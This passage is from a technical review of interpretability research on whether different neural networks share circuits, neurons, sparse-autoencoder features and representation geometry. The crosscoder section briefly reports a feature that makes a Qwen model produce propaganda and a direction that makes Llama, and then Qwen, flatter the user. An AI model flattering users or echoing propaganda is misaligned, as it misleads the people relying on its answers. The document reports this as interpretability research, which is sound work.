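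They then applied it to IOI in GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.9 billion parameters. The average score was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier circuit analyses, in which Pythia models of different sizes used one circuit and GPT-2 models used another. If the result is right, researchers can study IOI in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply the explanation to one with 2.8 billion, but they can't assume it holds for GPT-2.

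The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the model family. In every pair thought to share an algorithm, both models also came from the same family, so differences in training text or architecture might lower the score between families even if the algorithm were the same. Two pairs from different families were also unexpectedly similar, Pythia-160M with GPT-2 Medium and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 Small, and Sun and Toneva can only guess why. A better test would compare models from different families that are known to share an algorithm.

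### Two models of program code

Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, compared model families using a fixed list of concepts, made up of 58 Python and 57 Rust language elements. The models were Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and a DeepSeek-Coder model of about the same size.

For each concept, Wilam wrote prompts that use it in different ways, such as loops over different kinds of data, and kept the neurons that were active in all of them. Other prompts contained the keyword without the concept, such as the word "for" in a comment. Removing the neurons active in those prompts leaves the ones that respond to the concept itself. If 200 neurons are active for loops and 150 of them are also active for the keyword alone, the concept's fraction is 50/200, or 0.25.

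Concepts with high fractions in one model tended to have high fractions in the other, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But the fractions peaked earlier in DeepSeek (layers 6 to 7 of 32) than in Qwen (layers 17 to 19 of 28). Each model also used some of the same neurons for equivalent constructs in Python and Rust. DeepSeek had about twice as many of these shared neurons as Qwen, but the constructs that shared the most neurons in one model tended to share the most in the other.

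Wilam concludes that the content of the representations is universal but their organisation is not. The evidence for shared content is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Wilam attributes much of the variation in the fractions to how ambiguous each keyword is, which is a property of the programming language. So two models could produce similar rankings because they process the same ambiguous words, much as Fu and colleagues found that word frequencies alone can produce matching spikes. Wilam reports no comparison with untrained models to rule out this possibility. The difference in depth also depends on a single cutoff for counting a neuron as active, which Wilam applied to every layer of both models even though the typical size of activations can differ between them.

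Removing a concept's neurons tests whether the model uses them. Wilam ran this test only for Python in Qwen. For four of the seven concepts in the main results, removal clearly hurt the concept more than it hurt the bare keyword, and more than removing random neurons did. Two other concepts passed narrowly, and one failed.

### Operations as vectors

The same operation can also appear as a vector that a model adds to its residual stream. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, gave models prompts that demonstrate a task, such as a list of words with their opposites. They used patching to find the few heads that contribute most to carrying the task, averaged each head's output over many such prompts, and added up the averages:

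v = Σ_h ā_h

Here ā_h is the average output of head h. Adding v to the residual stream in a middle layer makes the model do the task on a new word, even when the prompt contains no examples. The vectors also work in ordinary sentences unlike the original lists. They often contain information about which words are possible answers, but that information alone does not reproduce the effect. Adding the vectors for two tasks produces, to some extent, a combination of both tasks.

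*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a related method that takes a task vector directly from the residual stream instead of selecting attention heads. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) finds that both methods capture similar information. In its experiments, however, adding function vectors did not make Gemma 3 models perform a task without examples, so this method, at least, does not produce the effect in every model family.

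Vectors from two models aren't directly comparable, because each is expressed in the coordinates of its own model's residual stream. Across models, though, a few heads write a description of the task that later layers can use. Injecting a vector has the same limitation as editing a fact. It shows that later layers respond to the vector, but not that the model relies on it in normal use.

In *AlgoTrace*, Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2026) extended function vectors to single steps in long chains of reasoning. Their main task was the travelling salesperson problem, in which the goal is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. They grouped the hidden states of Phi-4, a Microsoft language model, into 50 clusters and examined the text each cluster occurred in. One cluster corresponded to choosing the nearest city next, and another to checking an answer. For each cluster of interest,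 they averaged the outputs of 35 attention heads, then added the resulting vector while the model worked on new problems.

| Vector added | Routes that always go to the nearest city | Number of routes tried | Words about checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the nearest city | +56% | +72% | +104% |
| Generate a route | +5% | +144% | +25% |
| Compare and check | +30% | +48% | +707% |

Each vector had the largest effect on its own behaviour, but some had large effects on other behaviours too. The figures are higher than the typical effect because each is the highest value over six layers and several strengths.

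Lippl and colleagues found more selective effects using vectors for naming the first or last point on a path, which they extracted from short, simple prompts. When they added the first-point vector while Phi-4 was solving a travelling salesperson problem, the model mentioned the first city of its route more often, but not the last. The last-point vector did the reverse. Vectors extracted from mathematics competition problems made Phi-4 try more routes and choose the nearest city more often.

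Combining vectors gave less consistent results across models. One vector made Llama-3-8B find the end of a path, and another made it choose the larger reward. Adding the two together let it choose the end point with the larger reward almost as well as when the prompt contained examples. Combining vectors this way worked in some Phi and Qwen models but not in others, so the models may combine operations in different ways.

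### Functions, languages and strategies in code

*LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (Christensen, Ray and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct evidence that models combine separate parts. The researchers tested whether a model represents what a program computes separately from the program's language and its strategy (recursion or iteration).

Christensen and colleagues gave 26 models prompts that each described a program and ended with the same words. Once a model had processed the prompt, they blocked its access to the description, so it had to write the program from what it had stored at the final words. The models strongest at coding could often still do so. The researchers chose the best three, two Gemma 4 models and Qwen3.6-27B, along with the recurrent model RWKV-7.

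Suppose the prompt asks for a Java program that adds up the digits of a number, and the researchers want one that multiplies them. If Z(f, λ) is the stored state for function f in language λ, they compute

Δ = average over λ′ of [Z(multiply, λ′) − Z(add, λ′)]

where λ′ runs over languages other than Java. If the state is roughly the sum of a part for the function and a part for the language, the language part cancels, and adding Δ to the Java state changes only the function. In a harder test, the prompt specified neither the function nor the language, and the researchers added a separate edit for each.

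The new programs had to pass six unit tests. In all four models, edits from other languages generally achieved most of the effect of edits from the same language. Function and language edits worked well together, but adding a strategy edit was much harder. None of this worked in Pythia-6.9b, which had little training on code.

The same additive structure appears in both transformers and a recurrent network. But the researchers picked strong models and four tasks that the models could solve without access to the description. They also worded each description the same way in every prompt, which they think raised the success rate. The separation is also incomplete, because a strategy edit taken from Haskell made one model write Java in a Haskell-like style.

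To test whether the stored state was simply a copy of the prompt, the researchers gave each model an example program and transplanted the resulting state into a prompt without the example. With the example in its prompt, Gemma-4-31B repeated it exactly in 39 of 40 cases. From the transplanted state, it wrote a correct program in 32 cases, and none was identical to the example. RWKV-7 reproduced the example exactly in 35 of 40 cases from its transplanted state, so its state seems to be a much more literal record.

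Christensen and colleagues also trained small transformers on artificial data in which eight "languages" expressed the same three "functions". Models that could attend only to the last eight tokens passed the combined function and language test 99% of the time, while models with full attention passed 9% of the time despite predicting the data equally well. Storing the task at the end of the prompt had little benefit for the full-attention models, because they could always attend to the description. They may still have a reusable representation somewhere else, so a failed edit at one location is weak evidence that a model lacks the primitive.

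## Sparse features compared across seeds and architectures, from 2024

### Neurons that recur across seeds

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues tested whether language models share units smaller than attention heads and circuits. They matched individual neurons across models, much as Li and colleagues had done with image classifiers. They ran five GPT-2 models, trained from different seeds on the same data, on 100 million tokens and correlated the activity of every neuron in the first model with that of every neuron in the other four.

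With tens of thousands of candidates, any neuron will have a partner that resembles it somewhat by chance. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the search after replacing the neurons in each layer with random mixtures of them, and subtracted the result. This gives a neuron's excess correlation:

ϱᵢ = average over the other models of (maxⱼ ρᵢⱼ − maxⱼ ρ̄ᵢⱼ)

Here ρᵢⱼ is the correlation of neuron i with neuron j, and ρ̄ᵢⱼ is the correlation of neuron i with mixture j. If a neuron's correlations average 0.85 with its best partners and 0.25 with its best mixtures, its excess correlation is 0.6.

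The researchers called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, a cutoff they acknowledge is arbitrary. In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons qualified. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M but higher in GPT-2 Small, at 4.16%. The models in each comparison differed only in their seed, so models that also differ in data or architecture should share even fewer neurons.

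The few universal neurons usually have a clear meaning. The most common kind responds to one word or part of a word, and often has several near-duplicates in the same model. Of the 26 letters, 18 have a universal neuron that responds to the letter itself and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. Other universal neurons respond to a comma in the previous token, to position in the text, to plurals or negation, or to topics such as places in Canada.

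Gurnee and colleagues also found that, from about halfway through the network, more and more neurons raise the probability of a related set of tokens, such as years. At the very end, neurons that lower the probability of such a set become more common instead. This pattern was nearly identical in all five seeds of GPT-2 Medium and similar in five Pythia models of different sizes. It fits weak universality, since largely different neurons play the same roles in each model.

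Other recurring neurons adjust the model's confidence. An entropy neuron has large output weights that hardly affect any token's score directly. Its output makes the residual stream larger, so the final LayerNorm shrinks everything else in the stream. This makes the probabilities more even while mostly preserving their order. Researchers have since also found entropy neurons in Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

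Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five GPT-2 Small models through training. On average, 4.74% of neurons were universal after 100,000 steps, a quarter of the way through, and 5.71% after 300,000. More than 80% of the neurons universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. Most universal neurons therefore form in the first quarter of training, but the study has no earlier checkpoint to show when.

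When Nandan and colleagues also set the universal neurons to zero, the models' predictions changed substantially, while zeroing all the other neurons reportedly changed them very little. Taken literally, this would mean that GPT-2 Small hardly needs 94% of its feed-forward neurons, which is hard to reconcile with the large role of feed-forward layers in the fact-tracing experiments. Universal neurons also tend to have larger weights, so a fairer test would compare them with non-universal neurons of similar weight.

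### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The low share of universal neurons may say more about neurons than about what models have in common. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not perpendicular. Two neurons can hold three features this way, with the directions

a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87), c = (−0.5, −0.87)

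If only b is present, the hidden state is (−0.5, 0.87). Its dot products with a, b and c are −0.5, 1 and −0.5, and ReLU removes the negative ones, leaving only b. If a and b are both present, the state is (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so ReLU leaves the right features, a and b, but at half strength. If all three are present, they cancel out. Superposition therefore works only if few features are present at once. Neither neuron stands for a single feature, so another network could contain the same three features without having a matching neuron.

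The sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that Ye and colleagues compared with feed-forward keys try to recover such features from a model's hidden states. An SAE has a single hidden layer:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder turns the hidden state h into a much longer list z, which says how active each feature is. The decoder adds up the features' directions, which are the columns of W_dec, in those proportions. Training minimizes

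‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second keeps most features at zero. In the example above, an encoder with the rows a, b and c and no constants would recover any single feature exactly. TopK SAEs have no penalty term and instead keep the k largest entries of z and set the rest to zero.

An SAE also has its own random seed, so when researchers compare two models through their SAEs, a mismatch can come from either the models or the SAEs.

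### Matching features between Pythia and Mamba

Wang and colleagues, who also traced Mamba's induction circuit, used SAEs to compare Pythia-160M with a Mamba model of similar size. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after each of Pythia's 12 blocks and each of Mamba's 24, and recorded every feature's activity on a million tokens. They correlated each Pythia feature with every Mamba feature and kept the highest value for each, which they call the maximum pairwise Pearson correlation.

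Suppose a Pythia feature has the activities 0, 0, 3 and 1 on four tokens, and Mamba has three features:

| Mamba feature | Activity on the four tokens | Correlation with the Pythia feature |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0, 0, 1, 3 | 0.33 |
| Second | 2, 2, 0, 0 | −0.82 |
| Third | 0, 0, 6, 2 | 1 |

The maximum is 1 because correlation ignores scale. Without the third feature, the maximum would be 0.33, even though the first Mamba feature is active on exactly the same tokens as the Pythia feature.

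The average maximum correlation between Pythia's features and Mamba's was 0.74. For reference, Wang and colleagues also compared two seeds of Pythia, which gave 0.76, and two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia model, which gave 0.81. More than 30% of Pythia's features had a partner in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95, but individual neurons showed almost no similarity between the two models. Results for RWKV, a recurrent model, supported the same conclusions.

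Changing the architecture thus lowers the average by only 0.02 more than changing the seed does. Most of the gap between 0.74 and a perfect score appears even when only the SAE changes. But Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, so each feature had twice as many candidate matches there, which may have raised its score slightly.

Features also tended to match at the same relative depth. For example, the best match for a feature in Pythia's layer 3 was most likely to be around layer 6 of Mamba. High-low frequency detectors in image classifiers also tended to appear at similar relative depths across networks.

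The best matches are mostly simple features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark, a digit or a prefix. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the complexity of features, and the more complex ones had lower correlations. This could mean that models share fewer complex features, but it could also be a product of the measure, because two features for the same broad theme may respond most strongly to different examples, as with the first Mamba feature in the table. Features with correlations below about 0.2 mostly had no clear meaning.

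The single-token matches are weak evidence that the two models learned the same thing. Both models use the same tokenizer, and any network that keeps track of the current token could contain a feature for it. The neuron comparison doesn't address this. It shows that neurons are a poor unit, but it doesn't show what score the SAE features of two unrelated models would get.

### Two SAEs for the same model

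Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, questioned whether SAE features are properties of the model. They trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same layer of the same model, with the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They then matched features one to one between the two SAEs to maximize the total similarity of their directions, once for encoder directions and once for decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

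Two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, with 32,768 features each, shared 42% of their features. Two trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared only 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the same Pythia layer, about 35% of an SAE's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The shared fraction was lower for larger SAEs and rose with longer training.

Features without a counterpart were harder to interpret on average, but some were clear. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to fragments inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE usefully divides up a model's activations but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses.

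The average correlation of 0.81 that Wang and colleagues found between SAE seeds and the shared fraction of 42% measure different things. Wang and colleagues compared when features are active, not their directions, and let several features share one partner. They also used ReLU SAEs with a penalty, which Paulo and Belrose found to be more consistent than TopK SAEs. Both results still indicate that the SAE contributes much of the variation.

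### What the unstable features contribute

In June 2026, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues replied in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that features which fail to recur matter little. They trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 layer and estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another SAE with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

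| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold per feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The ReLU SAE was the most consistent but reconstructed the hidden states least accurately. Training the TopK SAE on more data stabilized more of its features, but about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

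Gerasimov and colleagues compared the importance of the two groups by removing features from the SAE's reconstruction and inserting the result into GPT-2. They removed four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features are active less than half as often. Removing the stable features still damaged both the reconstruction and next-token prediction far more. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned word fragments more often (38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% for stable features).

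The comparison covers only stable and unstable features, the two extremes. In the TopK SAE with 64 active features, 38% of the features fell in between, and these may include important ones that a single SAE would miss.

The second part of the reply is that features can fail to recur because different sets of directions can describe the same plane. In the example with two neurons and three features, another SAE could turn all three directions by 60 degrees, and then no feature in one SAE would have a cosine above 0.5 with any feature in the other. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect in artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lay in one plane. SAEs from different seeds almost always recovered the other 80, while each of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

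In GPT-2, the unstable features from one seed lay close to the subspace of those from another, but this subspace is large. Measured by effective rank, the unstable features fill 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. Two random subspaces that each fill 60% of a space would also overlap heavily, so the overlap alone is weak evidence. More persuasively, a classifier trained to recognize unstable features by their directions worked about as well on other seeds as on the seed it was trained on.

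SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights had few stable features, so the recurrence depends on what the model learned. Automatic descriptions of the random model's features could still score well, which means a feature can be interpretable without being reproducible.

### Common features and larger dictionaries

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer an explanation for why only some features recur. They assume that a model builds each hidden state from a few items in a fixed set of "atomic" features. They prove that, under certain conditions, any smaller set that still describes every state exactly must use at least twice as many features for some state.

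If a dictionary has one word for a tree beside a sidewalk but no word for either alone, describing a lone tree takes two words, "sidewalk-tree" and "no-sidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more efficient once the two also occur apart. Peng and colleagues proved that a small SAE with a suitable sparsity should therefore learn the most common atomic features, and that larger ones should keep these and add rarer ones.

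The tests used two embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 4,096 features had a match in SAEs of all five larger sizes, up to 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. With principal component analysis, which looks for the directions of greatest variation instead of sparse features, the shared percentage was mostly 0% and at most 15%.

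This counts against the idea that SAEs simply diverge as they grow, but is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's result. A large SAE can contain nearly all the common features of a small one and still differ from another large SAE in the rare features that make up most of its dictionary.

Earlier studies reviewed in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) found that a broad feature in a small SAE can split into narrower ones in a larger SAE. A specific feature can also absorb part of a general one, so that a feature for words beginning with L fails to respond to "lion". Peng and colleagues found cases in which a broad feature disappeared as the SAE grew and returned at a still larger size, as their theory predicts. Their results concern SAEs trained on the same model, so they don't show whether two models share the same basic features.

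### Do matched features have the same effect?

Two features can have the same direction but respond to different inputs. In November 2026, Li, in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether removing a feature changes a model in the same way as removing its match from another SAE. The models were the image encoders DINOv2 and SigLIP. If δ is the change in the encoder's output after the first removal and δ′ the change after the second, the error is

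ε = Σ ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ ‖δ‖²

where the sums run over a set of images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, so a match with the same effect at half the strength just passes. Li tested 2,560 pairs in each of three settings.

| Setting | Features per SAE | Active features per token | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 512 | 304 (12%) |
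| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 1,338 | 1,057 (41%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 2,016 | 1,790 (70%) |

No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or used an SAE with random decoder directions. Every pair that passed had encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7, but 208 of the 512 pairs above that threshold at DINOv2's layer 6 failed. Studies that match features by direction alone therefore probably overstate how many are interchangeable.

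Most failures are already visible in the layer where the features are removed. If c is the cosine of the two directions, ρ the cosine of the two patterns of activity, and r the ratio of their sizes, the error in that layer is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

Even if the directions are identical and the sizes are equal, this value exceeds 0.25 when ρ is below 0.875. A test based on this formula correctly predicted the outcome for at least 98.6% of the pairs in each setting.

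Li also tried to replace a feature with a weighted combination of all the features in the other SAE, which might have the same effect if poorly matched features were only different ways of dividing up a shared subspace. Among pairs with a cosine of 0.7 or less, the combination passed at most 11 times in any setting. The shared-subspace explanation may still hold for directions in GPT-2, but a shared subspace doesn't guarantee that one SAE's features can reproduce the effect of another's.

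### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder avoids matching features afterwards by learning one dictionary for two models. Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method in 2024. The models process the same text, and an encoder combines their hidden states x_A and x_B into one list of feature activities fᵢ. Each feature has a direction in each model:

x̂_A = Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢᴬ and x̂_B = Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢᴮ

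Training minimizes the sum of the two reconstruction errors while keeping few features active. Researchers then compare the lengths of a feature's two directions:

Rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

A feature with a value near 0.5 counts as shared. Features with values near 1 belong to model A, and those near 0 belong to model B.

This objective favours shared features. Suppose the crosscoder has room for one more active feature. A shared feature that removes 1 unit of error in each model lowers the total error by 2, while a feature that removes 1.5 units in model A alone lowers it by 1.5. The crosscoder will learn the shared feature, although the other would remove more of model A's error. The number of shared features is therefore a biased estimate of how much the two models have in common.

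Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, corrected for this by dividing the dictionary into three parts in advance. One part can reconstruct only model A, one only model B, and the rest both. With S for the shared part, the loss is

‖x_A − Σ_{i in A or S} fᵢ dᵢᴬ‖² + ‖x_B − Σ_{i in B or S} fᵢ dᵢᴮ‖²

plus a small auxiliary term. In artificial data with 2,048 known features, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this version found more of the exclusive features than a standard crosscoder but usually also raised more false alarms.

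The researchers then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, setting aside 5% of the features as exclusive. One Qwen feature controlled agreement with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it made the model produce propaganda about Tiananmen Square, and weakening it made the answer more truthful. A Llama feature had a similar effect on claims of American superiority. The researchers also compared GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B and found a GPT-OSS feature that controls refusals over copyright.

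Jiralerspong and Bricken also tested whether the dictionary's shared features could transfer a direction from Llama to Qwen. They took a direction that makes Llama flatter the user, found the shared features most similar to it, and combined those features' directions in Qwen. Adding the combined direction to Qwen made it flatter the user too. The original direction was not a feature in the dictionary, so the crosscoder had learned a correspondence between the two models that extends beyond its own features.

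This method can find candidate differences but can't measure how much two models share, because the researcher decides in advance how many features will be exclusive. Most of the supposedly exclusive features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also depended on the seed. In three runs with the same settings, the Communist Party feature appeared every time and the American one twice. Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that when a feature is exclusive to one model, the other may still represent the concept in another way.

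### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) uses a crosscoder to compare an ordinary (dense) transformer with a mixture-of-experts model. Both models had five layers, used the same number of parameters per token, and were trained on the same billion tokens of code, scientific papers and stories. A standard crosscoder classified many features as shared even though their directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. Chaudhari and colleagues took this as a sign that the standard method overstates how many features the models share.

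The low cosine similarities don't support that conclusion. Independently trained models have unrelated axes, so even a shared feature would normally have a different direction in each. Other evidence does show that the crosscoder is biased.

To correct the problem, they required a subset of features to have the same direction in both models. The final dictionary had 18,940 shared features, 3,226 specific to the dense model, and 910 specific to the mixture-of-experts model. They interpret the last two numbers as a sign that mixture-of-experts models learn fewer but more specialized features. That may be true, but forcing features to have identical directions in unrelated coordinates could distort the counts. They also didn't compare two seeds of one architecture, so the imbalance could come from variation between training runs.

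### One dictionary for several models

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to four language models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four share the same features. In half the training steps, one randomly chosen model alone selects the active features, so that the dictionary also works when only one model is available.

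When used with one model at a time, the dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as SAEs trained separately for each model. A typical feature's activity had a correlation of about 0.79 between models, 1.8 times as high as when the researchers matched separate SAEs after training. But training directly rewards this agreement, because each model's feature activities must also reconstruct the other models' hidden states. The result therefore shows that a common dictionary is possible, but doesn't show that the models would arrive at one independently.

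Adding a new model is a better test. Ognev and colleagues froze the dictionary and trained only an encoder and a decoder for Qwen3.5-2B, in which three of every four blocks use linear attention. With the frozen dictionary, the new encoder and decoder reached 97% of the explained variance of an SAE dedicated to that model. The new encoder is trained to reproduce the features that the original models select, but it is only a linear map followed by ReLU, so it can succeed only if the new model already represents much of the same information in a form that such a simple encoder can extract.

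*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports a similar result with a different method, which translates every model's hidden states into a common space and then trains a single SAE there. For the same text, two models shared about 24 of their 32 active features, a Jaccard index of about 0.6. Pairs that included OLMo, which the SAE had not seen in training, overlapped just as much.

Ognev and colleagues found less similarity in what the features do. They scored how well each feature reflects the input and how strongly it affects the output, then correlated these scores between models. The correlations averaged 0.52 for input and 0.48 for output. The same description often fits a feature in all four models, and strengthening the feature pushes each model towards the same concept, but the later layers use it partly differently in each model.

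## Similarity of whole representation spaces, from 2024

Matching features requires a sparse autoencoder or a shared dictionary, and each can distort the comparison. Researchers can avoid both by comparing only which inputs each model represents as similar. This also lets them compare models that process different kinds of data, such as an image classifier and a language model, as long as every image has a caption.

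### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Photographs and texts correspond to the shadows, and the events that produced them correspond to the real objects.

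Their mathematical argument concerns an idealized world in which every kind of data records every event without losing information. A network learns to distinguish observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. At the optimum, the dot product of its vectors for events a and b is, up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of how many times more often two events occur together than they would by chance. It doesn't depend on whether a network learns from pictures or words, so both kinds of network arrive at the same similarities.

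Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence in real networks. First, the more tasks a network is trained on, the fewer representations work well enough for all of them, so networks trained on many tasks have fewer ways to differ. Second, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Third, training favours simple solutions, and they think this bias is stronger in larger networks. These are hypotheses, and the second assumes that different objectives have similar optima.

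### Mutual nearest neighbours

To measure convergence, Huh and colleagues list the k nearest neighbours of each item in both models and calculate what fraction the lists share:

m = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Suppose two models each place five items along a line, and k is 1. The vision model puts the dog near the wolf because they look alike, while the language model puts it near the cat because both are pets.

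| Item | Vision position | Language position | Nearest in vision | Nearest in language | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 0 | 0 | Dog | Cat | 0 |
| Dog | 1 | 5 | Wolf | Cat | 0 |
| Cat | 3 | 4 | Dog | Dog | 1 |
| Car | 10 | 12 | Bus | Bus | 1 |
| Bus | 14 | 13 | Car | Car | 1 |

The score is 3/5, or 0.6. Two unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average, which is 0.25 here.

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and set k to 10. For each pair of models, they compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models. The scores reached only 0.16, which is well above the chance level of 0.01 but means that the models shared fewer than two of every ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

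Part of the gap may come from the captions, which never describe everything in a picture. More detailed captions gave higher scores. The choice of caption can also affect which models seem most aligned. When each item had a single caption, a sentence encoder with 22 million parameters in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) scored higher than every seven-billion-parameter language model tested. On a set of video clips, the encoder fell behind the Pythia models after a correction for the noise that single captions add.

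### Chance similarity in wide and deep networks

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, February 2026) argued that much of the apparent convergence comes from the size of the networks. The first problem is width, because with a fixed number of inputs, the CKA score of two unrelated representations rises roughly in proportion to the number of entries in their vectors. The chance level of the nearest-neighbour score depends only on the number of neighbours (k) and the number of inputs (n), not on width.

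Depth also tends to raise the highest similarity score by chance, because deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare. Larger models are usually both wider and deeper, so their scores can rise even if their representations are no more alike.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both with a permutation test. They shuffle which caption belongs to which image, using the same shuffle for all layers, and again keep the highest score over all layer pairs. After many shuffles, they take a threshold τ that only about 5% of the scores exceed. The calibrated score is

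s_cal = max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

A small model that scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.16 has a calibrated score of 0.14/0.84, or 0.17. A large model that scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40 has a calibrated score of 0.10/0.60, which is also 0.17, so its apparent advantage disappears. Mahner and colleagues rescaled their scores in a similar way.

Gröger and colleagues applied the test to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The table shows how strongly each measure's scores correlated with the language models' capability.

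| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (the mismatch left after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

They concluded that models converge in which items they place near each other, but not in overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian hypothesis, because Aristotle wrote about relations between things. Even among close neighbours, distances did not match across models, and a version of CKA that responds mainly to short distances showed no alignment after calibration.

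The claim about overall geometry is less secure than the one about neighbours. In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues showed in *From Plato to Aristotle* that calibrating the maximum over layers can itself remove a trend. In the first LLaMA family, it turned an upward trend in CKA with model size (0.68) into a downward one (−0.85). When they chose a middle layer or the last layer in advance, calibration did not change the trend's direction. Calibration removes a known error, but the result still depends on how researchers choose the layers.

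### More items, closer neighbours

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found a different weakness in the nearest-neighbour score by searching for neighbours in larger collections. In a collection of 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other car. With millions of images, a vision model and a language model can make reasonable choices that no longer match, as when the vision model finds a car in the same pose and the language model finds a caption about the same make.

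| Collection searched | Score, k = 10 | Score, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 image-text pairs | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million image-text pairs | 0.008 | 0.001 |

The score stayed stable when k was kept at 1% of the collection's size. Two models trained on the same kind of data also kept agreeing at a fixed k, so the drop isn't inevitable. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. They also found that, among recent language models, stronger ones no longer aligned better with vision models.

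Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop to distance, because a fixed number of neighbours covers a smaller region as the collection grows. The two accounts are compatible. The "local" agreement in the original test was agreement about fairly large regions.

### Trees and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) objected that Gröger and colleagues had changed two things at once. The nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. The paper therefore proposed a measure that is global but ignores exact distances.

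For each model, the method connects all n items with the n − 1 links that have the smallest total length, which form a minimum spanning tree. The score is the fraction of links that the two models' trees share. In the example with five items, the vision tree links wolf to dog, dog to cat, cat to car, and car to bus. The language tree links wolf to cat, cat to dog, dog to car, and car to bus. The trees share two of their four links, so the score is 0.5.

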